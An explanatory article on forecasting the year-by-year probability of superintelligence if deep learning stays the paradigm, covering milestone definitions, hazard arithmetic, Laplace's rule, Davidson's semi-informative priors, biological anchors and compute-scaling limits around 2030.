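# The yearly probability of superintelligence if deep learning remains the paradigm

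## What a year-by-year forecast of superintelligence says

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. People have been guessing for decades when ASI, or the human-level AI expected to precede it, will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) records that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Because Legg's forecast attaches a probability to its date, it allows for a much earlier or later arrival. A complete forecast gives a probability for every year, and these probabilities form a curve.

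Developers build today's AI with deep learning. They train large neural networks, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers, by changing those numbers in small steps that reduce the network's errors (gradient descent). A forecast of superintelligence may assume that deep learning remains the main method, or it may allow for another method replacing it. A figure such as "10% in 2029" therefore means little unless the forecaster says which event it refers to, what conditions it assumes, and whether those conditions include the event not having happened before 2029.

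### The event

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across cognitive work, is the loosest of the usual terms. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the threshold at the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, has mostly stopped using the term and forecasts narrower milestones, each with a hypothetical test.

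| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone codes as productively as the human staff would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would prefer it, working alone, to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | It passes the AC test and, on 1% of the computing power, chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of top researchers |
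| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it can fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| ASI | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It does the same 95% of jobs, at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

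"Twice as far" has a definite meaning here. The group imagines an unlimited population of comparable humans, finds the percentile at which the AI would stand in it, and converts the percentile into standard deviations above the median, written s. The requirement is then

s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median)].

The median is at zero, so an ASI must be three times as many standard deviations above it as the best human is. If the best human in a profession is 5 standard deviations above the median, the ASI must be 15 above it.

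Genewein and colleagues define ASI more strictly, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They place a system that matches human experts across a broad set of tasks, which is roughly what TED-AI means, somewhere between AGI and ASI.

These differences affect the forecasts. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Forecasts can also differ for milestones that sound closer together. When Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all of them thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, but their probabilities for TED-AI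 before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Others, including the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), use the word "superintelligence" for both. Mowshowitz also warns that people who discuss timelines are often talking about different things, including a capability, an effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter.

Every ASI is by definition also a TED-AI, so the probability of ASI by a given date cannot exceed the probability of TED-AI by that date. The difference between the two probabilities depends on how long after TED-AI ASI arrives, which needs a separate forecast.

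### The condition that deep learning continues

Genewein and colleagues describe current practice as a sequence of stages. Developers pretrain a large transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to predict human-generated data. They then fine-tune it, partly by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results), and freeze its parameters. When in use, the model can reason through a problem with extra computation, retrieve documents and run software tools. Over the past year, the later training stages have started to use more computing power than pretraining.

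Deep learning remains the paradigm as long as gradient descent still trains the network, even with larger pretraining runs, more reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of use or better architectures. If the condition allowed only the present recipe, it would decide the answer in advance, because Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this recipe is insufficient even for human-level AGI. They expect researchers to add longer memory and continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use, and they class such additions as "evolutions" of the paradigm. They reserve "paradigm shift" for completely new architectures or optimization procedures. Their examples of possible shifts include analog computing and spiking neurons, which would be a departure from deep learning, and pretraining based on reinforcement learning, which could still be deep learning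 by the gradient-descent test.

The boundary is most disputed for continual learning. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that language models are hard to employ because they do not improve on the job. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student after one mistake and handing written notes to the next. He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing models, and gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032.

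Two replies argued that deep learning could supply the missing ability. Kokotajlo suggested that a company could get there gradually by fine-tuning its model on new experience every week, then every day, until a more elegant method replaced this makeshift one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that humans on the job mostly notice what went well or badly and adjust, which reinforcement learning could imitate. In his view, the gap between current AI and humans is a difference of degree, with AI worse at judging its own work and learning less from each example.

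A forecaster has to decide, at least provisionally, whether frequent fine-tuning can supply continual learning. If continual learning requires a different kind of system, futures in which it was the last missing piece no longer count towards a deep-learning forecast, and the probability goes down for every year affected.

Kokotajlo's published probabilities do not separate futures in which deep learning remains the paradigm from those in which it is replaced. In December 2025 Kokotajlo named continual learning and data efficiency as the two limitations of the current paradigm that seemed especially plausible, but thought scaled-up versions of existing systems might automate AI research without overcoming either, with paradigm shifts following soon after. In a November 2026 discussion with the researcher Ege Erdil, hosted by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo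 again said that once AI does the research, limits such as data inefficiency "will melt away relatively quickly". A forecast of this kind includes futures in which deep learning produces AI researchers that then replace it with another paradigm. Whether to count those futures as ones in which the paradigm stayed fixed is partly a matter of taste, but that should be settled before comparing two forecasts' probability curves.

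### The condition that nobody slows down

Many forecasters add a second condition, that no company or government deliberately slows development. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explicitly adopted this condition in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, so their forecasts now describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They acknowledged that they had been unclear before, because their supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for slowdowns while some of them were assuming there would be none.

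*Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (Oscar, December 2026) reports a Swift Centre panel's estimates of how long deliberate pacing, whether voluntary or mandatory, would delay TED-AI. The panel gave a 19% chance of a delay of a year or more. Combining its answers with the AI Futures Project's November forecasts made the median dates for TED-AI 7 to 9 months later. That calculation assumes pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI is near or far. Oscar expects pacing to be more likely on longer timelines, because governments would have more time to legislate, so the late part of the curve probably shifts further than the calculation implies.

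### Yearly probability, cumulative probability and hazard

With the event and the conditions settled, three quantities describe the forecast.

The yearly probability, p(t), is the chance, judged today, that the event happens in calendar year t.

The cumulative probability, F(t), is the chance that superintelligence has arrived by the end of year t. It is the sum of the yearly probabilities up to and including that year.

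The hazard, h(t), is the chance that the event happens in year t if it has not happened before:

h(t) = p(t) / (1 − F(t−1)).

The denominator is the probability that the event has not happened by the start of year t. It starts at 1 and can only fall, so the hazard is never smaller than the yearly probability, and the ratio of the hazard to the yearly probability grows as the years pass.

Rearranging the formula gives p(t) = h(t) × (1 − F(t−1)). Subtracting this from 1 − F(t−1) leaves the chance that the event has still not happened at the end of the year:

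1 − F(t) = (1 − F(t−1)) × (1 − h(t)).

Each year multiplies the remaining chance by one minus that year's hazard. Over a run of years, the chance of no arrival is therefore the product

1 − F(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

If the hazard is 10% a year, the probability that superintelligence has not arrived after three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the cumulative probability that it has arrived is about 27%. Adding the hazards would give 30%, which is too high, and after eleven years it would give 110%, which is impossible.

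### A forecast by presidential term

Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI from early 2026 shows how differently these quantities can behave. As of March 2026, it put 28% on the US presidential term that ends in January 2029, 35% on the next term, 13% on the one after that, and 24% on everything later. Kokotajlo's dates have since moved much earlier, but the same arithmetic applies to any other forecast.

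The hazard for the current term is 28%, since there is no earlier period to subtract. The probability that TED-AI doesn't exist by January 2029 is 72%, so the hazard for 2029–2033 is 35/72, or about 49%. That leaves 37%, so the hazard for 2033–2037 is 13/37, or about 35%. As a check, multiplying the probabilities of no TED-AI in each period gives 0.72 × 0.51 × 0.65, or about 0.24, which matches the 24% left after subtracting 28%, 35% and 13% from 100%.

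The terms differ in length because only about 2.8 years of the current one were left. If the yearly hazard is constant within a term of n years and the hazard for the whole term is H, the yearly hazard is 1 − (1 − H)^(1/n). For the current term, this is 1 − 0.72^(1/2.8), or about 11%.

| Period | Probability | Average probability per year | Chance of no TED-AI before the period | Hazard for the period | Hazard per year |
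|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 10% | 100% | 28% | 11% |
| 2029–2033 | 35% | 9% | 72% | 49% | 15% |
| 2033–2037 | 13% | 3% | 37% | 35% | 10% |
| Later | 24% | – | 24% | – | – |

The forecast's average yearly probability of TED-AI falls from 10% in the current term to 9% in 2029–2033, while the yearly hazard, the chance that TED-AI arrives in a year if it hasn't already, rises from 11% to 15%. Someone who reaches January 2029 without TED-AI, and has learned nothing else in the meantime, should therefore think each coming year more likely to bring it than the years just past. But the 2029 hazard is a judgement made in 2026 about a situation that may never arise, and in practice anyone in that situation would have learned a good deal by then and would revise the whole forecast.

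### Why the mode, the median and the mean differ

Year-by-year forecasts of superintelligence are skewed to the right. Superintelligence cannot arrive earlier than now, but it could arrive very late, so the curve rises to an early peak and then declines over decades. The mode, median and mean are common summaries of such a curve, and each gives a different date. The mode is the single most likely year, the median is the date by which superintelligence has a 50% chance of having arrived, and the mean is the average of all possible dates weighted by probability.

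The most likely year of arrival, the median and the mean can differ even when the hazard is constant. Suppose that each year superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving if it hasn't already. The probability that it arrives in a particular year is then 10% for the first year, 9% for the second and 8.1% for the third, and keeps falling. The most likely year is the first, the median is the seventh and the mean is the tenth.

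In Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, the most likely year for TED-AI to arrive was 2028, with only a 27% chance that it would have arrived by then. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the median as December 2030. The most likely period depends on the unit of time used, because 2028 falls in the current presidential term but the most likely term is the next one.

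The mean arrival date depends heavily on the tail. If the probability for each of the three terms sits at the middle of its period, the mean is about 2035 when the remaining 24% falls on average in 2050, and about 2047 when it falls on average in 2100. The median is the same in both cases. If the forecaster gives any probability to TED-AI never arriving, the mean is not finite, which is a good reason why forecasters seldom quote it.

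Newspapers have already misled readers by confusing a forecast's most likely year (its mode) with its median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but a note they added afterwards explains that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at the time, and Lifland's was 2031. When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared the old mode with output from the new model's median settings. That comparison, from 2027 to December 2030, makes Kokotajlo's forecast seem to have slipped by about three and a half years, but his median slipped by about two and a half.

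Claims about a falling yearly probability need the same care. Patel wrote in 2025 that if AGI does not arrive this decade, "the yearly probability of AGI craters" after 2030, at least under deep learning. Patel argued that the computing power used for training cannot keep growing at its recent pace, and that the easier algorithmic improvements will be gone by then. Both reasons concern a world that has reached 2030 without AGI, so they support a lower hazard.

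The yearly probability could fall sharply even if the hazard, meaning the chance that TED-AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, stayed constant. If we start from the 72% chance of no TED-AI by January 2029 and assume a hazard of 15% a year from then on, the yearly probability falls by two-thirds, from about 11% in 2029 to 3.5% in 2036. In Kokotajlo's forecast, the yearly probability falls partly for this reason and partly because the hazard drops after 2033, from 15% to 10% a year. That drop makes sense because if TED-AI still hasn't arrived by then, some obstacle probably proved hard. But the 10% hazard is nearly the same as the 11% for the current presidential term, while the average yearly probability is only a third of what it was during that term.

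## Estimating the yearly chance from the years without success

Kokotajlo's hazards of 10% to 15% a year rest on detailed judgements about AI. A much simpler method uses little more than the number of years people have tried and failed to build human-level AI. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown probability p of success.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used this approach to ask how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He began by assuming that p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

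The rule that follows needs no calculus. Picture p as a random number between 0 and 1, and give each year its own random number from the same range. A year succeeds if its number falls below p, which happens with probability p, as it should. A run of n failures then means that p is the smallest of n + 1 random numbers. Each of those numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of n failures is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 failures is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next year fails too, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Therefore

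P(success next year, after n failures) = 1/(n + 2).

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an easy way to remember this, which is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then take the share of successes.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting year. AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting from 1956 through 2026 gives 71 years without success and a chance of 1/73, or about 1.4%, for 2027. Counting from 2012, when deep learning had its breakthrough in image recognition, gives 15 years without success and a chance of 1/17, or about 5.9%. After n years without success, the rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) over the next m years. For the next ten years, that is 12% with the 1956 start and 38% with the 2012 start. The cumulative chance reaches 50% in 2098 with the earlier start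 and in 2042 with the later one.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson suggests counting the years without success from a date before which failure tells us very little about the chances afterwards. For a forecast about deep learning, that favours 2012, because hardly anyone could train large networks before then. But researchers had already worked on neural networks for decades, and counting from their first big success leaves out most of the years in which they failed.

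A worse problem with Laplace's rule is that it starts with too high a chance of success. In 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting each month as a trial instead of each year raises the ten-year chance to 99%. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956. The 5.9% estimate from starting the count in 2012 depends largely on the rule's initial assumption of a 50% chance that AGI would arrive that year.

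### Davidson's first-trial probability

Davidson kept the trials but replaced Laplace's starting assumption. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and each year learned only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

A beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, describes the uncertainty about p. Two numbers fix its shape. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of "virtual successes", v, determines how slowly failures change the forecaster's mind. After n failures the hazard is

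h = 1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. To choose v, Davidson considered how far failures should move the estimate. If the estimate starts at 1/100, a hundred failures lower it to 1/1100 when v is 0.1, to 1/200 when v is 1, and to 1/110 when v is 10. Davidson found the first change much too large and the last much too small, and used v = 1 for most of his report.

With v = 1, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after n years is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n), and the yearly probability for year n, judged at the start, is

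p(n) = (N − 1) / ((N + n − 2)(N + n − 1)).

This is a beta-geometric distribution. A geometric distribution describes the wait for a success when the yearly chance is known, and the beta-geometric averages geometric distributions over a beta distribution of possible yearly chances. It has a very long tail. With N = 300, the chance of AGI reaches 50% after 299 years, and there is a 6% chance that it takes more than 5,000 years.

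The result now depends almost entirely on N, which Davidson estimated from four reference classes, groups of past or present projects that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
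| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Other high-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The first class draws on 11 successful projects with a median completion time of 75 years. Davidson adjusted the cautious estimate because a list of successes leaves out the failures. The second class assumes two transformations in history, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Two events spread evenly over ten thousand years would give a tiny yearly chance, so Davidson assumed that such events are more likely in years with more technological progress. The third class is a check, because assigning a high chance to every ambitious technology would imply far more breakthroughs than anyone expects.

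Davidson called all four arguments "fairly weak" and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. Counting from 1956 gives 64 failures by the end of 2020. The central value then implies a 16/379 chance, or about 4%, of AGI by the end of 2036, and the ends of the range imply 1.5% and 9%.

A low first-trial probability also makes the starting date matter much less, because someone who expected a project to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. With N = 300, counting from 1956 gives a probability of 1/371 for 2027, and counting from 2012 gives 1/315, both about 0.3%.

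### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a poor choice of trial if the effort going into AI grows unusually fast. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, or as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system.

To account for the number of researchers, we can compare AI's growth with that of a typical field. The US research workforce grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. Each year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.6 ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become 164, the 16 years to 2036 become 41, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 41/(299 + 164 + 41), or about 8%. AI's faster growth raises the estimate even though it also adds to the count of past failures.

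Measuring research effort by computation requires a rate for converting between computation and researchers. OpenAI found that seven years of better algorithms cut the computation needed for one image-recognition task 44-fold, while total AI researcher-years roughly doubled. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the same work, therefore treated 1% more researchers as equivalent to about 5% more computation, so that a 20% increase in computation equals one ordinary year. Averaging this version with others based on the computation in a human lifetime or in all of evolution gave a central estimate of 15% by 2036.

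The final estimate combines all three kinds of trial and assigns some probability to AGI being impossible. It gives less weight to versions of the model that predicted AGI before 2020, because AGI did not arrive by then.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start of the clock | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on calendar years / researcher-years / computation | 50 / 30 / 0% | 30 / 30 / 30% | 10 / 40 / 40% |
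| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson set the weights by intuition. The central estimate implies a yearly chance of about 0.5% if spread evenly over the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, and the high estimate implies about 1.2%.

### Why uncertainty makes the hazard fall

In this model, the hazard falls after every failure even though p never changes. The same happens in any forecast that mixes several possible constant chances, whatever the shape of their distribution.

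Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of AGI is 1% or 20%. The hazard for the first year is the average, 10.5%. A year without AGI has a 99% chance if the 1% figure is right and an 80% chance if the 20% figure is right, so each failure shifts the forecaster's belief towards 1%. The hazard is 9.5% after one failure, 3.0% after ten and 1.3% after twenty. It falls because the forecaster's belief changes, while the true yearly chance stays at either 1% or 20%.

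The general proof takes one step. A failure multiplies the weight on each possible value of p by 1 − p, which shrinks the high values most, so the average must fall. The size of the fall is

h(before) − h(after) = Var(p) / (1 − h(before)),

where Var(p) is the variance, a measure of how spread out the forecaster's beliefs about p are. In the example the variance is 0.009, and dividing by 0.895 gives a fall of one percentage point, as above. The hazard stays constant only if the variance is zero, that is, if the forecaster is certain of p.

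Calendar-year trials therefore always make next year the most likely year for AGI, as even a constant hazard would.

### How growing effort can make it rise

The hazard for a calendar year depends on the chance per trial and the number of trials in that year. Failures lower the chance per trial, but faster growth in effort can add enough trials to raise the hazard anyway. With Davidson's exchange rate, a year in which the largest training computation doubles contains nearly four ordinary years of trials, and a year in which it quadruples contains nearly eight. The hazard rises only if growth accelerates. If growth is steady, each year contains the same number of trials, so the hazard falls as failures accumulate.

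The result is different if a trial is a fixed amount of work, such as one researcher-year. Each trial becomes less likely to succeed as failures accumulate, but a growing field runs more trials every year. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within the first million researcher-years, and total researcher-years grow by 11% a year. The yearly hazard is then about 1% when the total stands at 100,000, 5% at one million and 9% at ten million, and it levels off just below 10%.

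Davidson rejected this version, partly because the hazard would stay just as high after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort without success. This is a weak objection to using it for the next decade, since no field can grow exponentially for a thousand years. Davidson's more serious objection is that fixed amounts of work imply that the forecaster already knows roughly how much research AGI needs. In the example, 80% of the probability lies between about 110,000 and 9 million researcher-years, which differ by less than a factor of 100.

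An upper limit on the difficulty also makes the hazard rise. One of Davidson's computation models spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the twenty orders of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations, so each has a 4% chance of being the one that suffices. The lower figure is enough to run a human brain for about two weeks, and the upper is an estimate of all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors. The other 20% of the probability lies above 10⁴¹. The hazard is 4% for the first order of magnitude and 4/24, or 17%, for the last, because only 24% of the probability remains by then. This model gave a 15% to 29% chance of AGI by 2036, depending on spending.

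AGI may require several separate achievements rather than a single success. In that case, the hazard starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly falls. Davidson found that this changed the estimate for 2036 by less than a factor of two, as long as the forecaster does not know how many achievements remain.

### How much weight the estimate can bear

The method deliberately ignores what AI can do. A year in which AI learns most of a programmer's job counts the same as a year in which it learns nothing, because both are years without AGI. When Davidson was writing, this probably made the near-term figures too high, since the AI of 2020 was plainly far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would have cut the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Those years have now passed without AGI, and the model includes them only as a few more failures and some growth in inputs.

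The 8% is also a probability for AGI, so, like a probability for TED-AI, it gives only an upper limit for superintelligence by the same date. Davidson accepted that the reference classes would fit superintelligence less well, and that the judgements behind them may be too rough to reflect small changes in the milestone. The model doesn't assume deep learning either, since it counts AGI built by any method as a success.

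The choice of trial also moves the central estimate from 4% to 15%, even when N is held fixed. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* denied that AI research has a clear-cut "first trial" and called the resulting forecast "useless". Davidson's report answers the first objection by treating trials as only a convenient way to produce a probability distribution over the effort AGI requires, which a forecaster can also choose directly. But the forecaster still has to decide how hard AGI looked in advance, which cannot be determined from the history of AI.

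Davidson presents the result as a starting point, to be moved up or down by evidence the model leaves out. It still rules out the common argument that decades of failure alone justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Anyone who goes that low must have thought from the outset that AGI would take many centuries, or have other evidence. High estimates also need other evidence. Going from 8% to 50% takes evidence that is about 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

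## From computing power to calendar years, and what a slowdown does

Davidson's method depends on a judgement about how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it. Another method is to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI and when developers will have that much. This suits a forecast that assumes deep learning, because larger training runs have so far been the most dependable way to make neural networks more capable.

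### The conversion formula

The calculation uses effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same capability with a third of the arithmetic operations, each operation counts as three. Forecasters measure growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If computation grows 3.6-fold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows by log₁₀(3.6 × 3), or about 1.03 orders of magnitude.

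The forecaster starts with a threshold distribution, a set of probabilities for how much effective compute the milestone requires. Write G(x) for the probability that 10ˣ operations are enough, and x(t) for the order of magnitude that the largest training run has reached by the end of year t. If the AI arrives as soon as the computation is available, the cumulative probability is F(t) = G(x(t)). The yearly probability is the part of the distribution that developers cross during the year:

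p(t) = G(x(t)) − G(x(t−1)).

Where the distribution is roughly flat, this becomes

yearly probability = probability per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude gained that year.

One of Davidson's models assigned a 4% probability to each of twenty orders of magnitude of computing power. A year that adds 1.03 orders of magnitude therefore gets about 4%, and a year that adds half as many gets about 2%.

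Suppose that growth, counted in orders of magnitude, becomes s times slower. The probability that would have fallen in one year is then spread over s years, so on a flat stretch of the distribution, each year after the slowdown begins gets 1/s of the probability it would have had. The chance of eventually reaching the milestone stays the same. A milestone that would have come m years after the slowdown began now comes s × m years after it, so later milestones are delayed longer.

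The formula leaves out the time developers need to learn to use new computation well. It also needs a projection of growth. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines a threshold distribution with projections of algorithmic progress, investment and the price of computation. It gives the probability that developers will have enough computation by each year. On its default settings, transformative AI has a high chance of arriving by 2050.

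### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ operations to train, and nobody knew how many AGI would take. Cotra guessed from comparisons with biology, or "biological anchors". Some started from the computing capacity of a human brain and varied how far ahead the AI must plan, from seconds to years. Another counted all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. Cotra combined the anchors into a weighted average, then used projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to convert it into dates centred on the 2050s.

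Those dates now look about twenty years too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, traces most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra came close on spending and chip prices. For algorithms, Cotra relied mainly on the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, and assumed somewhat slower progress for an AI that could transform the economy. This gave an improvement of about 30% a year, but the actual figure for frontier AI was about 200%. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple gains.

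Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year in total, as did Davidson in a 2023 update of the model. Epoch AI's data gave 10.7-fold, the product of 3.6-fold growth in computation and 3.0-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. That is 1.03 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.56, and algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference. In the forecast, effective compute had to grow by roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher. When John Crox reran Davidson's version in 2025 with Epoch AI's numbers, the forecast date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

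The strange anchors attracted much of the criticism but had little effect on the result. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and using only the human-brain anchor with a planning horizon of hours to days would have given nearly the same answer. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research identified a more serious fault in Cotra's use of single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress. A range would have included some fast rates and put more probability on the early years. With single values, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

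### The case for a slowdown around 2030

The argument that the yearly probability will fall after 2030 also depends on how fast training computation grows. Patel wrote in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that it was growing more than fourfold a year, and that chips, power and the share of GDP spent on training limit this growth. Vladimir Nesov did the calculations in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on the LessWrong forum.

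| Year | Training system | Operations for one model | Cost of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips (GPT-4) | 2 × 10²⁵ | – |
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100 chips | 3 × 10²⁶ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas | 4 × 10²⁷ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028, if the trend holds | – | 5 × 10²⁸ | $140 billion |
| 2030, if the trend holds | – | – | $770 billion |

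The speed of the largest training system grew about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Most of that growth came from spending, which rose about 2.35-fold a year, while the computation a dollar bought rose about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov thought companies might just be able to spend $140 billion in 2028, but not $770 billion in 2030 unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

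Once spending stops growing, computation grows only through the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in price, which adds 0.15 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.55. Training runs grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050. If algorithms contributed nothing and the threshold distribution were flat, a year in the 2030s would have about a quarter of the probability of a year in the 2020s.

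### Money, power, chips and data

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) found that investment, data, hardware and energy could all keep growing on trend until 2030. It named investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons growth could depart from the trend. Keeping up the pace becomes much harder after 2030.

**Money.** Spending in 2026 has far exceeded expectations. Wall Street's consensus for AI capital spending that year rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $777 billion for the largest data-centre companies, up from $416 billion in 2025. It also shows a consensus of about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and almost no growth from then to 2030. If that plateau happens, it will be the slowdown that Nesov described, a little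 early. But the consensus is a poor guide to 2030, since analysts raised their forecast for the current year by half in six months.

The companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their business brings in before investment, has been growing by about 23%. In June, Epoch AI expected capital spending to exceed operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth then requires borrowing or new investors, unless AI brings in more revenue. An August case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

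The leading AI companies can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they start at 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. From then on, they can grow only as fast as the total. For the total to grow fourfold a year, capital spending would have to more than double every year from about $1 trillion in 2027, passing $8 trillion in 2030, or some 7% to 8% of today's gross world product. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has started to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

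The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's total capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company forecasts a low double-digit number for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025. At that rate, it would reach almost 190 gigawatts in 2030, well over a third of average US electricity consumption.

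The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimated that chip production could support a training run of about 9 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. Nesov's trend reaches about 6 × 10²⁹ that year, so chip supply alone probably would not hold training runs below it.

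The time needed to expand production may matter more. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A large data centre takes one to three years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimated that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the resulting AI. Investors facing uncertain returns will want to see what one expansion earns before paying for the next, so longer projects mean slower growth. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend implies.

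There is little sign of this effect yet. The estimate started from OpenAI's computing budget growing 2.2-fold a year, but in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

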